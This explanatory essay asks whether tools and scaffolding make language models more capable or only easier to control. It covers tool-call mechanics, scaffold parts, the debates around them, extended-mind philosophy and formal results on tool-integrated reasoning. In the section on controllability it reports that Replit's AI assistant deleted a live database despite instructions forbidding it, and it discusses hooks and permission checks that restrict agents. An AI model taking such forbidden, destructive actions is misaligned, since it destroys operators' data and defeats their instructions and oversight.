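# Do tools and scaffolding make language models more capable, or only easier to control?

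## How tool calling and agent scaffolding work

A large language model is a computer program trained on a vast body of writing to continue whatever text it receives. Most people now use these models inside other software, called a scaffold or harness, which runs programs and web searches when the model's output calls for them, stores its notes, tests its work and limits what it can access. A model and its scaffold form an agent, which works on a task in repeated steps. The bare model is the same model answering in text alone, with no tools or scaffold. Researchers disagree about how much of an agent's success to credit to the model and how much to the scaffold.

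### What a model does on its own

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes the short sequence of steps in a single call to a model. Software converts the text into tokens, which are integers that index into the model's vocabulary. The model takes in these tokens and produces new ones, a few at a time. The software converts the new tokens back into text, and the model stops. The context window limits the total number of input and output tokens in a call. The model retains no information between calls, so a chat looks continuous only because the software resends the earlier messages with each new one.

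Language models can do much useful work without tools. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, lists summaries, translations and general-knowledge questions as examples. Other requests need tools, and Lambert gives two in *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents*, a 2026 lecture. A model without tools can't answer "Who is the president today?" because its training data ends at some date, although one web search would settle the question. If asked to move every research paper from a downloads folder into another folder and rename each by date, it can describe the move but can't carry it out. Lambert also gives the example of printing π to 50 digits, where the model might know the answer but make a mistake reciting it from memory. If the model instead writes a short program and other software runs it, the digits are calculated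 rather than recalled.

### One tool call, step by step

A tool call is a structured request that the model writes and other software executes, returning a result for the model to read. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* uses a weather service as its example.

The developer first declares the tool by giving its name (`get_weather`), a one-line description, and the arguments it accepts: `location` (a city and country) and `units` (either `celsius` or `fahrenheit`). OpenAI's software inserts the declaration into the text the model reads, in a syntax the model saw in training, so every declared tool takes up room in the context window. The model receives nothing else about the tool, so its input would be the same whether the code queried a national forecaster or a local thermometer.

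When a user asks for the weather in Paris, a model without tools has to guess or decline. A model with a weather tool can write the tool's name, `get_weather`, and a set of arguments in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data: `{"location": "Paris, France", "units": "celsius"}`. Nothing has happened outside the model yet. As Anthropic puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), also distinguishes a proposed call from an executed action. In its account, the surrounding software validates the proposal, runs it and, where necessary, rejects it.

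So the developer's program reads the request and checks it. Part of that check can happen while the model is still writing the request. Since 2024 OpenAI has offered a strict setting that forces the arguments to fit the declaration. This guarantees only their form, so it prevents a call with `kelvin` as the unit or with no location, but not a well-formed request for the wrong city named Paris.

The program then runs the weather lookup and gets back 25 degrees. It attaches the identifier of the call to this result, because a model can write several calls at once and each result must be matched to its call. If the lookup fails, the program can instead return an error message with a flag that marks it as an error, as Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes. Next, the program calls the model again and sends the tool declaration, the user's question, the model's request and the result.

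The model now reads a text that includes the temperature, and it writes "The weather in Paris today is 25C." If the user had also asked about Bogotá, the model could have written another tool call instead. If the weather service had returned 52 by mistake, the model would have had only that figure and whatever its training might suggest about Paris to go on. Each cycle of request, execution and reading is called a round trip, and it adds the delay of at least one more call to the model.

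Anthropic runs web search and some code on its own servers, so developers do not have to run every tool themselves. One request can trigger several searches before the developer gets an answer.

### From one call to an agent

Lambert writes the loop that repeats this cycle in about a dozen lines of Python. The program sends the conversation and the tool declarations to the model. If the reply contains no tool call, the program returns the text to the user and stops. Otherwise it runs each call, adds the results to the conversation and starts again.

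Bolin follows a real case through this loop. A user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model first replies with a call to the shell, the computer's command line, to run `cat README.md`, which prints the file. Codex runs the command, appends the file's contents to the prompt and calls the model again. The model may make more calls before it writes an ordinary message, "I added a diagram to explain the client/server architecture," which ends the turn. The user wanted the changed file, and the closing message mainly signals that the loop is over. The prompt grows with every call, and an agent can make hundreds in one turn, so when the prompt passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, a step called compaction.

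Some software calls a model many times without being an agent in this sense. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls a system a "workflow" if the programmer has fixed its path in advance, such as one call that drafts marketing copy and another that translates it. In an agent, the model's output determines the next step, so nobody can know the number of steps beforehand. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks where predictability matters. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly counts a system as an agent only if it has a loop.

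### The parts of a scaffold

The loop is the core of a scaffold, and most of the remaining code controls its inputs and outputs. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven coding agents and sorted it into seven subsystems. Guo and colleagues use six components, divided differently. Osmani's practitioner essay, *Agent Harness Engineering* (2026), gives a looser list. Six parts recur across these lists, though their names vary.

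| Part | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | State the task, the rules and the surroundings | Codex describes the folders it may write to, the current directory and the user's shell before the first user message (Bolin) |
| Tools | Turn requests into actions | Mini-SWE-Agent, a research system, has only a command line; Anthropic's Claude Code has 43 separate tools (Barbaste and colleagues) |
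| Memory | Selects what stays in the context window and stores the rest elsewhere | Mini-SWE-Agent keeps one ever-growing list; Codex also carries notes from session to session (Barbaste and colleagues) |
| Stopping rule | Ends the loop | A reply with no tool call, or a cap on steps or spending |
| Checks | Test the work and return errors to the model | A script runs the project's tests after each edit and passes on only the failures (Osmani) |
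| Permissions | Settle what runs, what needs a person's approval and what never runs | Codex combines written policy, a reviewing model and operating-system isolation (Barbaste and colleagues) |

The parts overlap in practice. A failed test belongs to the checks, but its error message also enters the context window, where it takes up limited space alongside the instructions and earlier results. Stopping can depend on either the model or the scaffold. The loop ends when the model writes a reply with no tool call, whether or not the work is complete. The scaffold can also end it by capping the number of steps, which Anthropic describes as a common way to keep control of a running agent.

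Mini-SWE-Agent, a scaffold of roughly 100 lines of code, implements or deliberately omits each of the seven subsystems described by Barbaste and colleagues. Its reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix real bugs from open-source projects, are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. Those scores come from different models at different dates, so they don't show how much the extra code helps solve tasks. Barbaste and colleagues say the difference between the small and large systems lies in safety, error recovery, cost management and ways for users to add features.

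The terms "harness" and "scaffold" have no settled meanings. Lambert uses them interchangeably, as is common. Barbaste and colleagues distinguish them slightly, using "scaffold" for the structural code and "harness" for the finished product around it. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, the harness runs the loop and the scaffold supplies access to tools and services. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) uses "scaffolding" for the code that arranges an agent's inputs and outputs and sits between the agent and its tools. The term "evaluation harness" has a different meaning and refers to software that wraps a whole agent to test it.

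### Training, tools at run time, and orchestration

"This model can use tools" may refer to how its developer trained it, the tools someone gave it for a particular job, or the code that ran the job. Different people often do these things months apart, and each can change without the others.

Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. According to Lambert, developers start with recorded examples of successful tool use, which teach the model how to format a call and which tool to choose. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks in simulated computer environments and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. They exclude the tools' outputs from the training signal so that the model does not learn to predict what outside systems will return. Training can also make a model more reliable with particular tools. Anthropic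 trained Claude on thousands of successful runs using Anthropic's own declarations for tools such as a shell and a text editor, and it tells developers that Claude calls these more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing.

Giving a model tools at run time changes only the text it reads. A developer can add `get_weather` to one request and drop it from the next without changing the model's weights. Even a model with extensive tool training cannot act if the request declares no tools and no surrounding software executes its calls.

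Orchestration is the code that runs the calls, orders the steps, trims the history and ends the loop. Lambert reports an NVIDIA experiment on how scaffolds interact with training. Researchers trained one model by the same method on the same tasks inside two different coding scaffolds, Codex and Qwen Code. Before this training, the model solved 3.8% of SWE-bench Verified inside Codex and 34.6% inside Qwen Code, whose conventions it already handled well. Afterwards it solved 26.4% inside Codex and 35.2% inside Qwen Code. The initial gap of about thirty points arose with identical weights, and training in the unfamiliar scaffold closed most of it. Each scaffold has its own tools and instructions as well as its own loop code, so the loop code may account for only a little of the gap. Guo and colleagues describe developers training models to handle planning, checking and error recovery, for which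 the models once relied on scaffolds.

### Early history

Researchers began attaching outside resources to language models around 2020, first by feeding them retrieved documents. WebGPT, in 2021, browsed the web to answer questions. Mialon, Dessì and colleagues (2023) surveyed this work in *Augmented Language Models* and defined a tool as an external module whose output enters the model's context, a definition that still fits. ReAct, in October 2022, left the weights alone and used prompts to make a model alternate between written reasoning and actions. Toolformer, in 2023, instead trained the model to use tools. Its developers had a model insert possible calls to a calculator, a calendar or a search engine into its own training text, ran the calls, kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict, and trained the model further on the text with those calls included. The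 early gains from tools, measured on models that are long obsolete, were uneven. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, Google's PaLM model solved 17% when it answered directly, 54% when the prompt showed it how to reason in steps, and 58% with a calculator added. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, also reasoning in steps, scored 46.9% with or without the calculator. PAL, a method in which the model writes a program and an interpreter runs it, reached 72%. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, trace the later movement from prompting to supervised training and, from about 2024, to reinforcement learning.

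### Capability, controllability and reliability

Capability means the tasks a system can complete, so any claim about capability needs to specify the system. An agent with a code interpreter may be able to print π to 50 digits even if the model inside it cannot do so alone.

Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds over repeated runs, small changes and faults, as distinct from its average score. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows from aviation and nuclear engineering to divide it into four dimensions: consistency when the same task runs again, robustness to reworded instructions or failing tools, predictability (whether stated confidence matches actual success), and safety, which here means only a bound on how much damage a failure does. To measure how consistent outcomes are, the paper takes p, the share of runs that succeed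 on each task, computes (2p − 1)², and averages the result over all tasks. Two agents that each score 50% can get opposite results on this measure. If one solves the same half of the tasks on every run, p is always 1 or 0 and its consistency is 1. If the other solves every task half the time, p is always 0.5 and its consistency is 0. A user can limit the first agent to the tasks it solves, but has to check every result from the second.

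Controllability is how far an operator, the person or organisation running the system, can restrict, predict, check and correct what it does. It differs from reliability, which describes the system's behaviour rather than the operator's control over it. The two can change independently, and either can change while capability stays the same.

Rabanser and colleagues cite a case at the software company Replit, whose AI assistant deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it. An instruction is text in the context window, and a model may fail to follow it. Osmani recommends putting such rules in a hook, a script that the scaffold runs at a fixed point, such as before every tool call. Suppose an operator adds a hook that refuses any command to delete tables in the live database. The model's weights and tools are unchanged, so the agent is as capable and reliable as before on tasks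 that don't require the deletion. For example, if it used to fix a certain kind of bug in eight runs out of ten, it still does. But the operator now has a restriction that holds whatever the model writes, at least for the commands that the hook's author thought to list.

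## The arguments about what tool use shows

A hook that blocks an agent from deleting a database adds control without changing the model, so its contribution is clear. Most agent successes are harder to interpret. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to multiply 87,654,321 by 98,765,432. The model writes a short Python program, the scaffold runs it, and the user gets the correct product. Some people conclude that the answer shows nothing about the model because Python did the multiplication. Others judge the agent by its correct answer and think it hardly matters what the model could do alone. One could also see the program itself as the main benefit, because anyone can read, rerun or forbid it.

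### The tool did the work

The multiplication example goes back to QueensGambit (2025), *Reasoning is not model improvement*, a pseudonymous essay that drew a long discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News. OpenAI had presented its model o1 as one that reasons. According to QueensGambit, o1 multiplied large numbers by writing Python, running it in a sandbox (an isolated place to run code) and returning the result, whereas earlier versions of ChatGPT had attempted the arithmetic themselves and often failed. QueensGambit argued that tool use had become a substitute for solving hard problems. The essay also argued that tool use was limited, because everything built on top of a model depends on the model's ability to write correct code, which QueensGambit thought had stopped improving.

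As premises and conclusion, the argument runs:

1. The tool carried out the step that made the task hard.
2. What a tool carries out is no evidence of what the model can do.
3. So the agent's success is no evidence of what the model can do.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, tested the premise about the hard step. He sent o1 the multiplication above through OpenAI's programming interface, where a model has only the tools that a developer declares, and he declared none. The model worked through long multiplication in text, using 2,357 tokens at a cost of 14 cents. GPT-5 did the same multiplication with Python using 140 output tokens, for about a fifth of a cent. Willison had checked only the first and last few digits of o1's answer, and another reader later found that one digit was wrong. Without tools, the model followed the right procedure and came very close,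 but its answer was incorrect.

QueensGambit corrected the essay, changing the claim to be about ChatGPT-5 instead of o1 and adding that GPT-5 scored 26.3% with Python and 13.5% without it on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems. Both sides can cite these figures, because Python roughly doubled the score, but even without it the model solved problems that most people could not begin.

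The work a tool does can still be evidence about the model, because the model wrote the call. A commenter posting as tptacek pointed out that chaining tool calls is itself a large improvement in models, one that had reached mainstream products only about a year earlier. An interpreter doesn't help a model that never calls it, gives it the wrong numbers or misreads the result. How much a call reveals depends on the task. The program `a*b` shows little more than that the model recognised a multiplication and copied two numbers correctly. Fixing a bug through a command line shows more, because the command line only prints files and runs what it receives, while the model has to find the fault and write the repair.

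Models have also kept improving, despite the claim that they had stopped. QueensGambit wrote in the discussion that GPT-5 was nowhere near deriving a theorem for the first time, as Pythagoras did. Seven months later, a general-purpose OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejected the suggestion that outside software such as the proof checker Lean had helped, saying "when humans reason, we don't use Lean."

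A model's success without tools doesn't settle whether it reasons. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that models probably work by approximate retrieval from their training data, which falls somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning. His laboratory replaced a model's correct written steps with wrong or irrelevant ones and saw no loss of accuracy on a formal reasoning task. If he is right, the text o1 wrote during its long multiplication doesn't reliably show how it reached the answer. But this doubt is about models working without tools, and it applies whether or not they also have access to them.

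These replies do not answer a narrower complaint from researchers at Megagon, an AI laboratory. They describe "Tool-Induced Myopia", in which a model with access to a calculator or a search engine returns a correct answer with weak or incoherent reasoning because it treats the tool's output as the answer instead of as evidence. In such cases, the agent's success does make the model's explanation seem better than it is. A careful version of the whole argument would make only claims this narrow, such as that an answer from Python is no evidence that the model can do the arithmetic without Python.

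### The agent succeeds, so the bare model's weakness doesn't matter

Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, uses a small example to argue for the opposite view. Some language models miscount the letter r in a word but can write the one-line Python function that counts it. Brooker (2025) concludes that the model and the function together make a system that solves problems the model can't. He grants that a better model could count the letters unaided, but at roughly a million times the cost per example. Writing code also gives a model access to decades of work on algorithms, including solvers for logic and scheduling problems that would be tedious to work through in prose.

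The general argument has these steps:

1. People use agents, so what matters is which tasks agents complete.
2. With its tools, the agent completes the task.
3. So it doesn't matter that the bare model fails at part of it.

The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) supports the idea that a model and its scaffold can together show abilities that the model does not show alone. Its example is Hanabi, a card game in which players must cooperate without seeing their own cards. Bare models failed to coordinate, but they played reasonably well with a scaffold that made them reason explicitly and verify their moves. In *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, Trott separates two questions that people often confuse: what abilities emerge when developers train a system to predict the next word, and what software equipped with such a system can do. An agent's success answers only the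 second question, though that may be enough for a buyer.

The first problem with this argument is its premise that the agent completes the task. Brooker's function helps only if something sends the question to it. If the model doesn't recognize that a request involves counting letters, it will guess as before. The model's weaknesses also return at each step the tool doesn't cover, such as choosing the tool, writing the program and judging the output. If the model writes the wrong program, a Python interpreter will still run it. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) observed that models wrote astonishingly good code for familiar problems and buggy or useless code for problems unlike their training examples.

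Some weaknesses have no tool to cover them. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that "You want the right answer for the right reason". That also applies where answers are hard to check. A computer can test whether code runs, and Lean can check a proof, but no comparable program exists for a diagnosis in a rare case or advice on whether to sell a company. In those cases the user depends on what the model can do by itself, so a weakness that tools hide on a benchmark can matter a great deal. How much it matters depends on how often the agent will need the missing ability with no tool to supply it.

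### Marcus and neurosymbolic AI

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, accepts that the tool's contribution is important and welcomes it. AI research has two old traditions. In one, researchers train neural networks on data. In the other, symbolic AI, they write explicit rules and programs, such as an equation or an IF-THEN statement, that apply to any input of the right form. Marcus has argued since 2001 for combining the two, an approach called neurosymbolic AI, because he thinks networks learn well but generalise badly and programs do the reverse. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared such hybrids to adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car.

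Marcus argues that OpenAI conceded the point in 2023 when it let its models call a Python interpreter. He cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that an interpreter is an enormously complex symbolic system, so a language model combined with one is neurosymbolic by definition. Marcus also cites performance results. Apple researchers asked models to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of rings between pegs, without writing code, and the models broke down at eight rings. Another group let models write code and got much better results. When xAI launched Grok 4, the model scored much higher on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam with tools than without them.

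Marcus returned to the subject in April 2026, after the source code leaked for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he points to a 3,167-line piece of conventional code in the agent, with 486 branch points and twelve levels of nesting. He argues that Claude Code owes its advantage to this symbolic machinery and not to scaling, the practice of training ever larger models on more data.

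Some readers objected that under so wide a definition, almost any deployed model is neurosymbolic. OpenAI had already screened GPT-3's output with simple text matching, and even the program that checks a user's password would count. One reader compared the claim to handing a student a calculator and calling the student neurosymbolic. In *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, a forum discussion of the 2025 essay, a commenter called it "a surrender", and another accused Marcus of retreating from the claim that language models are the wrong approach to a much weaker one. Others then quoted Marcus recommending hybrids in 2001, 2018 and 2022, and the second commenter withdrew the accusation.

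Researchers disagree with him on substance too. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, is known for the "bitter lesson", the claim that general methods with more computing power eventually beat hand-built knowledge. In an article carried by Scientific American, Sutton calls adding a hand-crafted symbolic element "probably a mistake". Yann LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches incompatible with the way neural networks learn.

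Marcus (2026) answered the charge of inconsistency in a post on X in May. Asked why he saw AI laboratories' use of harnesses and neurosymbolic tools as a failure, he replied "I don't!" and called the trend a vindication of thirty years of argument. His earlier writing supports him, since he had already argued in his 2018 critique of deep learning that nobody needed to abandon it. But in the 2025 essay he doubts that adding an interpreter to a language model will lead to general intelligence, and he still says Claude Code makes plenty of mistakes.

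Marcus's explanation of why Claude Code works is much less secure. Reading the source shows what a scaffold contains, but not how many more tasks the agent would fail without a given part, and the 486 branches may only handle messages and settings. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus cites an experiment by a team at Tufts University on a robotic version of the Tower of Hanoi. A hybrid with a symbolic planner solved the three-block puzzle in 95% of attempts, against 34% for the best neural model, and used nearly a hundred times less energy. It also solved 78% of attempts with four blocks, which it had not seen before, while both neural models failed. Marcus acknowledges that the team built the system for this purpose. The result is good evidence that planners help with planning puzzles, but weak evidence about general coding agents.

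### Tools mainly make a model easier to check and restrict

The case for control can be put like this:

1. Ordinary software can check a structured call, and refuse it, before anything happens. It can't do the same with free text.
2. Most of what tools contribute is this checking and refusing.
3. So tools mainly make a model easier to control, and add little to what it can do.

Several writers make points that support this conclusion without fully drawing it. Kambhampati and Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that one simple reason advanced reasoning systems work is that ordinary software guides and verifies the output of many of them. Some of Marcus's readers likewise described scaffolds as conventional programs that constrain an unpredictable one.

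The premise about checking holds for narrow tools such as `get_weather`. But a command-line tool may accept any command as text, so a command that erases the disk would pass a check on form. The more general the tool, the less such a check can rule out. Tools also create much of the danger that the checks contain. Replit's assistant could delete a live database only because its scaffold could execute what the model wrote. An operator who adds a permission rule to such an agent recovers some of the control lost by giving it the tool.

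On many tasks, including the weather lookup, tools contribute much more than checking. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) formalizes such cases in theorems about which problems a model can solve only with a tool. It also explains why checking is hard to separate from capability. Unit tests, type checkers and theorem provers let an agent drop a wrong line of work before building on it. When an agent sends a draft proof to Lean, the check lets a mathematician trust an accepted proof without reading every line. It also lets the agent discard a bad draft and try again, so the agent proves more theorems.

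### To whom an ability belongs

These arguments raise an older question about people, which is whether something outside the head can be part of their thinking. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees in the head takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Turning it on the screen takes about 100, plus 200 to find the button, and players do this partly to find out whether the shape will fit. If a brain implant rotated the shape as fast as the computer does, few people would deny that the rotation was part of the player's thinking, and the button does the same job. From such cases Clark and Chalmers draw what philosophers call the parity principle, that a process outside the head counts as part of thinking if it would count as part of thinking inside the head.

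They anticipate the objection that a calculator is easy to take away. They agree that the brain's portable resources are of interest in their own right and that an ordinary pocket calculator isn't among them. But they argue that what matters is whether a resource is reliably coupled to the person, and that brains fail too, in sleep or drunkenness. Their main case is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes every new fact in a notebook and looks it up when he needs it. They say the notebook counts as his memory because he consults it constantly, the information is readily available, and he accepts what he reads without further thought. They consider it arguable whether he must also have consciously endorsed each entry when he wrote it.

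Some of this applies easily to agents. Codex has a command line available at every step, whereas o1 in Willison's experiment had no interpreter, so the same arithmetic would count as part of Codex but not of o1. *The Library Theorem* (2026), a paper on models that search an indexed file system, treats the model and its files together as a different cognitive system rather than as a model with a tool. It adds a condition similar to Otto's constant use of his notebook. The files stop being part of the thinking if the model answers from its weights without using the index. Automatic acceptance applies less well to agents, because Otto has reason to trust his own handwriting, but an agent that accepts every web page it retrieves will repeat other people's errors.

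Philosophers disagree about whether parity is enough to show that a tool is part of a mind. Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke: why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Because it was coupled to the mathematician. They accuse the extended-mind view of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is to infer that something is part of a mind because it interacts closely with that mind. The nerve cells that drive a muscle, for example, are coupled to it but are not part of it. They argue that showing a notebook belongs to a mind requires a theory of what makes any process cognitive. They propose that cognition involves content whose meaning, unlike that of ink marks, doesn't come from social convention, and they point out that brains process information differently from DVD players, phones and other devices.

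In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark replies that nobody supposes the pencil thinks. No single neuron thinks either, and his question is whether the pencil is part of a process that does. Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread* (a different Adams), deny that the original argument commits the fallacy but add a further condition, that the whole system must take responsibility for what it means. An agent that stands by a search result after checking it against another source seems closer to meeting that condition than one that pastes the result into its reply. The parity principle can also be applied in reverse. Someone who feels sure that looking things up in a notebook isn't remembering can conclude that the same lookup inside the skull wouldn't be remembering either, and the examples alone don't settle which conclusion is right.

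Models add a complication, because a model may use tools itself as well as being a tool that a person uses. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, discuss "Digital Andy", a chatbot that draws on an external store of philosophical knowledge, and ask whether it counts as an extended system in its own right.

Much of the argument about what tool use shows can wait, as calculators illustrate. An accountant who uses one to add up a client's expenses gets credit for knowing which figures to include and for noticing an absurd total, but not for the addition. Nobody thinks the accounts are worse because a machine did the sum. A school that bans calculators from an arithmetic exam doesn't contradict the accountant's employer, because both know they are measuring different things.

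Another worry is that people lose skills when they rely on tools. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, defines competence as how well a person performs once the tool is taken away. He calls a tool complementary if using it builds that competence, as a map does, and competitive if using it erodes that competence, as satellite navigation can. In his mathematical model, competence grows with the share of steps that users do themselves and decays with the share they hand over. If access to the tool rises past a critical level, competence collapses, and it recovers only if access then falls far below that level.

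Using tools doesn't weaken a language model's unaided arithmetic, because tool calls leave its weights unchanged. Only further training could strengthen or weaken that skill.

### Three tests

Clark and Chalmers and their critics agree that Otto does worse without his notebook, but disagree about whether to call this a loss of mind. Experiments can measure how much worse an agent does when its tools or scaffolding are removed without settling that question, as long as each experiment changes only one thing.

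The most direct test is to remove the tool and see whether performance drops. In the early results on word problems, a calculator helped PaLM only slightly and text-davinci-002 not at all, so arithmetic was not what mainly held those models back. When performance does drop, the cause can be unclear. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n rings, or 255 for eight. A program of a few lines can print them all, but a model without tools has to write out each one correctly. If it fails, it may not have the procedure, or it may have made a single copying error. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the failures Apple reported came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have it. On tasks such as renaming files, removing the tool proves nothing about reasoning.

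One participant in the discussion of QueensGambit's essay doubted that anyone knows whether models or tools account for recent progress. Running an old model and a new one in the same scaffold tests whether the models have improved. If they had stopped improving, the two scores would match. ARC Prize, which runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, separates two kinds of score partly so that readers can tell the contributions of models and tools apart. However, a scaffold may suit one model better than another. In the NVIDIA experiment, the same model scored far lower in a scaffold it had not been trained for than in the familiar one, so a tester who had used only the unfamiliar scaffold would have badly underrated the model. The difference between a recorded score and the best the same model could reach with a better setup is called the elicitation gap.

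Researchers can test Marcus's explanation of Claude Code by keeping the model and changing the scaffold. If the symbolic machinery accounts for the advantage, the same Claude model should solve many fewer tasks inside a minimal loop with a command line. If the scores are close, most of the advantage comes from the model and its training.

Often there is no clean way to divide an improvement between the model and its scaffold. Suppose an old model solves 30% of tasks in an old scaffold and 40% in a new one, while a new model solves 60% and 80%. The new scaffold adds 10 points for the old model and 20 for the new. The total gain is 50 points, of which the new model alone brings 30 and the new scaffold alone brings 10. The remaining 10 appear only when the two are combined, and any rule for assigning them to one or the other is arbitrary. Seeing this requires testing all four combinations, but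 a comparison of last year's product with this year's covers only two.

To test the claim about control, a researcher can keep the same model, add a check to the scaffold, and count both forbidden actions and solved tasks. If forbidden actions fall and solved tasks stay level, the check has improved only control. If the check also returns error messages to the model and the model solves more tasks, the control argument does not account for that increase.

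## What a tool adds in theory

Removing a tool shows how far an agent's score falls with its current model, but not whether a better model could make up the difference on its own. Settling that takes an argument about what a model could ever produce without tools. In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Heng Lin and Zhongwen Xu of the Chinese technology company Tencent try to prove that a model with a Python interpreter can reach solutions that the same model can't reach in text. Several papers from 2026 address the question using the theory of computing machines and are more exact about which tools matter.

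### Which answers a model can reach

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, including its working, gives the probability of the whole answer. Lin and Xu call this complete text a trajectory and write p(y | x) for the probability that the model produces trajectory y in reply to question x. The model's support is the set of trajectories for which p(y | x) > 0, meaning every trajectory it could write in reply to x.

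The support includes too many trajectories to be useful. Models compute their probabilities with the softmax function, which never returns exactly zero, so any finite text that the generation rules allow has some chance of appearing (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025, *The Invisible Leash?*). The correct answer to a hard exam question is in the support of a weak model from 2019, but the model would almost never produce it. Lin and Xu therefore also use the empirical support, which keeps only the trajectories whose probability is at least some threshold ε. With ε = 0.001, these are the trajectories that turn up, on average, at least once in a thousand attempts.

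Lin and Xu start from a theorem, which they credit to Wu and colleagues, that reinforcement learning on text alone can't add a trajectory to the support, the set of trajectories the model has a nonzero chance of producing. The model learns only from its own attempts, so a trajectory with probability zero never turns up and is never rewarded. The training can only move probability among answers that the base model, meaning the model before this training, could already give.

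Wu and colleagues analyse an idealised case in which the probability of every correct answer is multiplied by the same factor, and all probabilities are then rescaled to sum to 1. If the base model is right in 10% of attempts and the factor is 9, the correct and wrong answers each have a total weight of 0.9 before rescaling, so the model ends up right half the time. Each correct answer becomes five times as likely. The correct answers keep their proportions to one another, and any that started at zero probability stays there.

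Since softmax never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, the theorem has little force as stated. It matters more whether training makes rare answers likely enough to appear in practice. Wu and colleagues measured this by sampling up to thousands of answers per question before and after training. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, reinforcement learning raised one small model's success on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but the base model also solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts at each. After training, a second model in the same series answered 48 questions that its base model had never answered correctly, but failed on 175 that the base model had. So the training mostly made the models more reliable on questions they could already answer. This limit comes from the kind of training, not from text itself. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on worked solutions,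 the number of questions it could solve within 256 attempts held steady or rose on all six mathematics benchmarks.

### The random-oracle proof

Lin and Xu's main theorem is that, for some threshold ε and some family of problems, the bare model's empirical support lies strictly inside the agent's. They argue that the agent can write everything the bare model can because it can choose never to call the tool. To show that the agent can also write something the bare model can't, they use a random oracle, a device from cryptography. This is an imaginary black box that returns m random bits for each new input and the same bits whenever that input is repeated.

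Suppose the task is to report the box's output for some input x. The agent writes a call containing x, the box returns its m bits, and the agent finishes its answer. Call the probability of this trajectory p. The bare model has the same weights, so Lin and Xu assume that it writes the text before and after the bits with the same probabilities. But it has to supply the bits itself, and all 2ᵐ strings are equally likely given x, so it writes the right one with probability 2⁻ᵐ. Its chance of producing the same trajectory is therefore p × 2⁻ᵐ.

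If the agent succeeds half the time and the string has 20 bits, the bare model succeeds about once in two million attempts. Any threshold between these two success rates, such as ε = 0.001, puts the trajectory in the agent's empirical support and outside the bare model's. With 256 bits, the bare model's chance of success is below one in 10⁷⁷.

The multiplication by 2⁻ᵐ is sound, but the argument depends on giving the agent information that the bare model has no way to work out. A mathematician without access to the box would do exactly as badly as the bare model, and more training or thought wouldn't help either of them. The proof is therefore a good description of looking things up. The temperature in Paris this afternoon and the contents of a file on someone's disk aren't random, but a model can't deduce them from the question. Lin and Xu informally extend the argument to web search, reasoning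 that the harder a retrieved passage is to predict, the less likely a bare model is to write it without searching.

The random oracle is a poor description of a Python interpreter, because anyone with enough patience can carry out the steps of a program by hand. Lin and Xu mention SHA-256, a standard method for turning a file into a 256-bit fingerprint, as a practical counterpart of the random oracle. But SHA-256 is a published algorithm, and a bare model that followed it without error would get the right bits without guessing. The same is true of the long multiplication that o1 got almost right in text. To show that a tool helps with computation, Lin and Xu need a different argument, one about length.

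### Short programs and long calculations

Suppose a problem requires checking ten million cases. In Python, the loop takes a few dozen tokens at most, and it would be no longer for ten billion cases. A model without tools, following the same procedure, has to write "for n = 1", do the check, write "for n = 2", and continue. At ten tokens per case, that comes to 100 million tokens. Lin and Xu capped their models at 16,384 tokens per answer, which would cover about 1,600 cases.

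Lin and Xu formalize this with a token budget B that covers everything in a trajectory, including the question, the model's own text, and the tool's inputs and outputs. Two trajectories count as the same strategy if they carry out the same algorithm. A strategy is in the feasible support under budget B if at least one trajectory that carries it out has a positive probability and uses no more than B tokens. The theorem states that the bare model's feasible support is strictly smaller than the agent's. The proof uses an algorithm that takes more written-out steps as the problem grows, while its program stays the same length. For any budget B, they choose a problem size n_B large enough that the written-out steps no longer fit.

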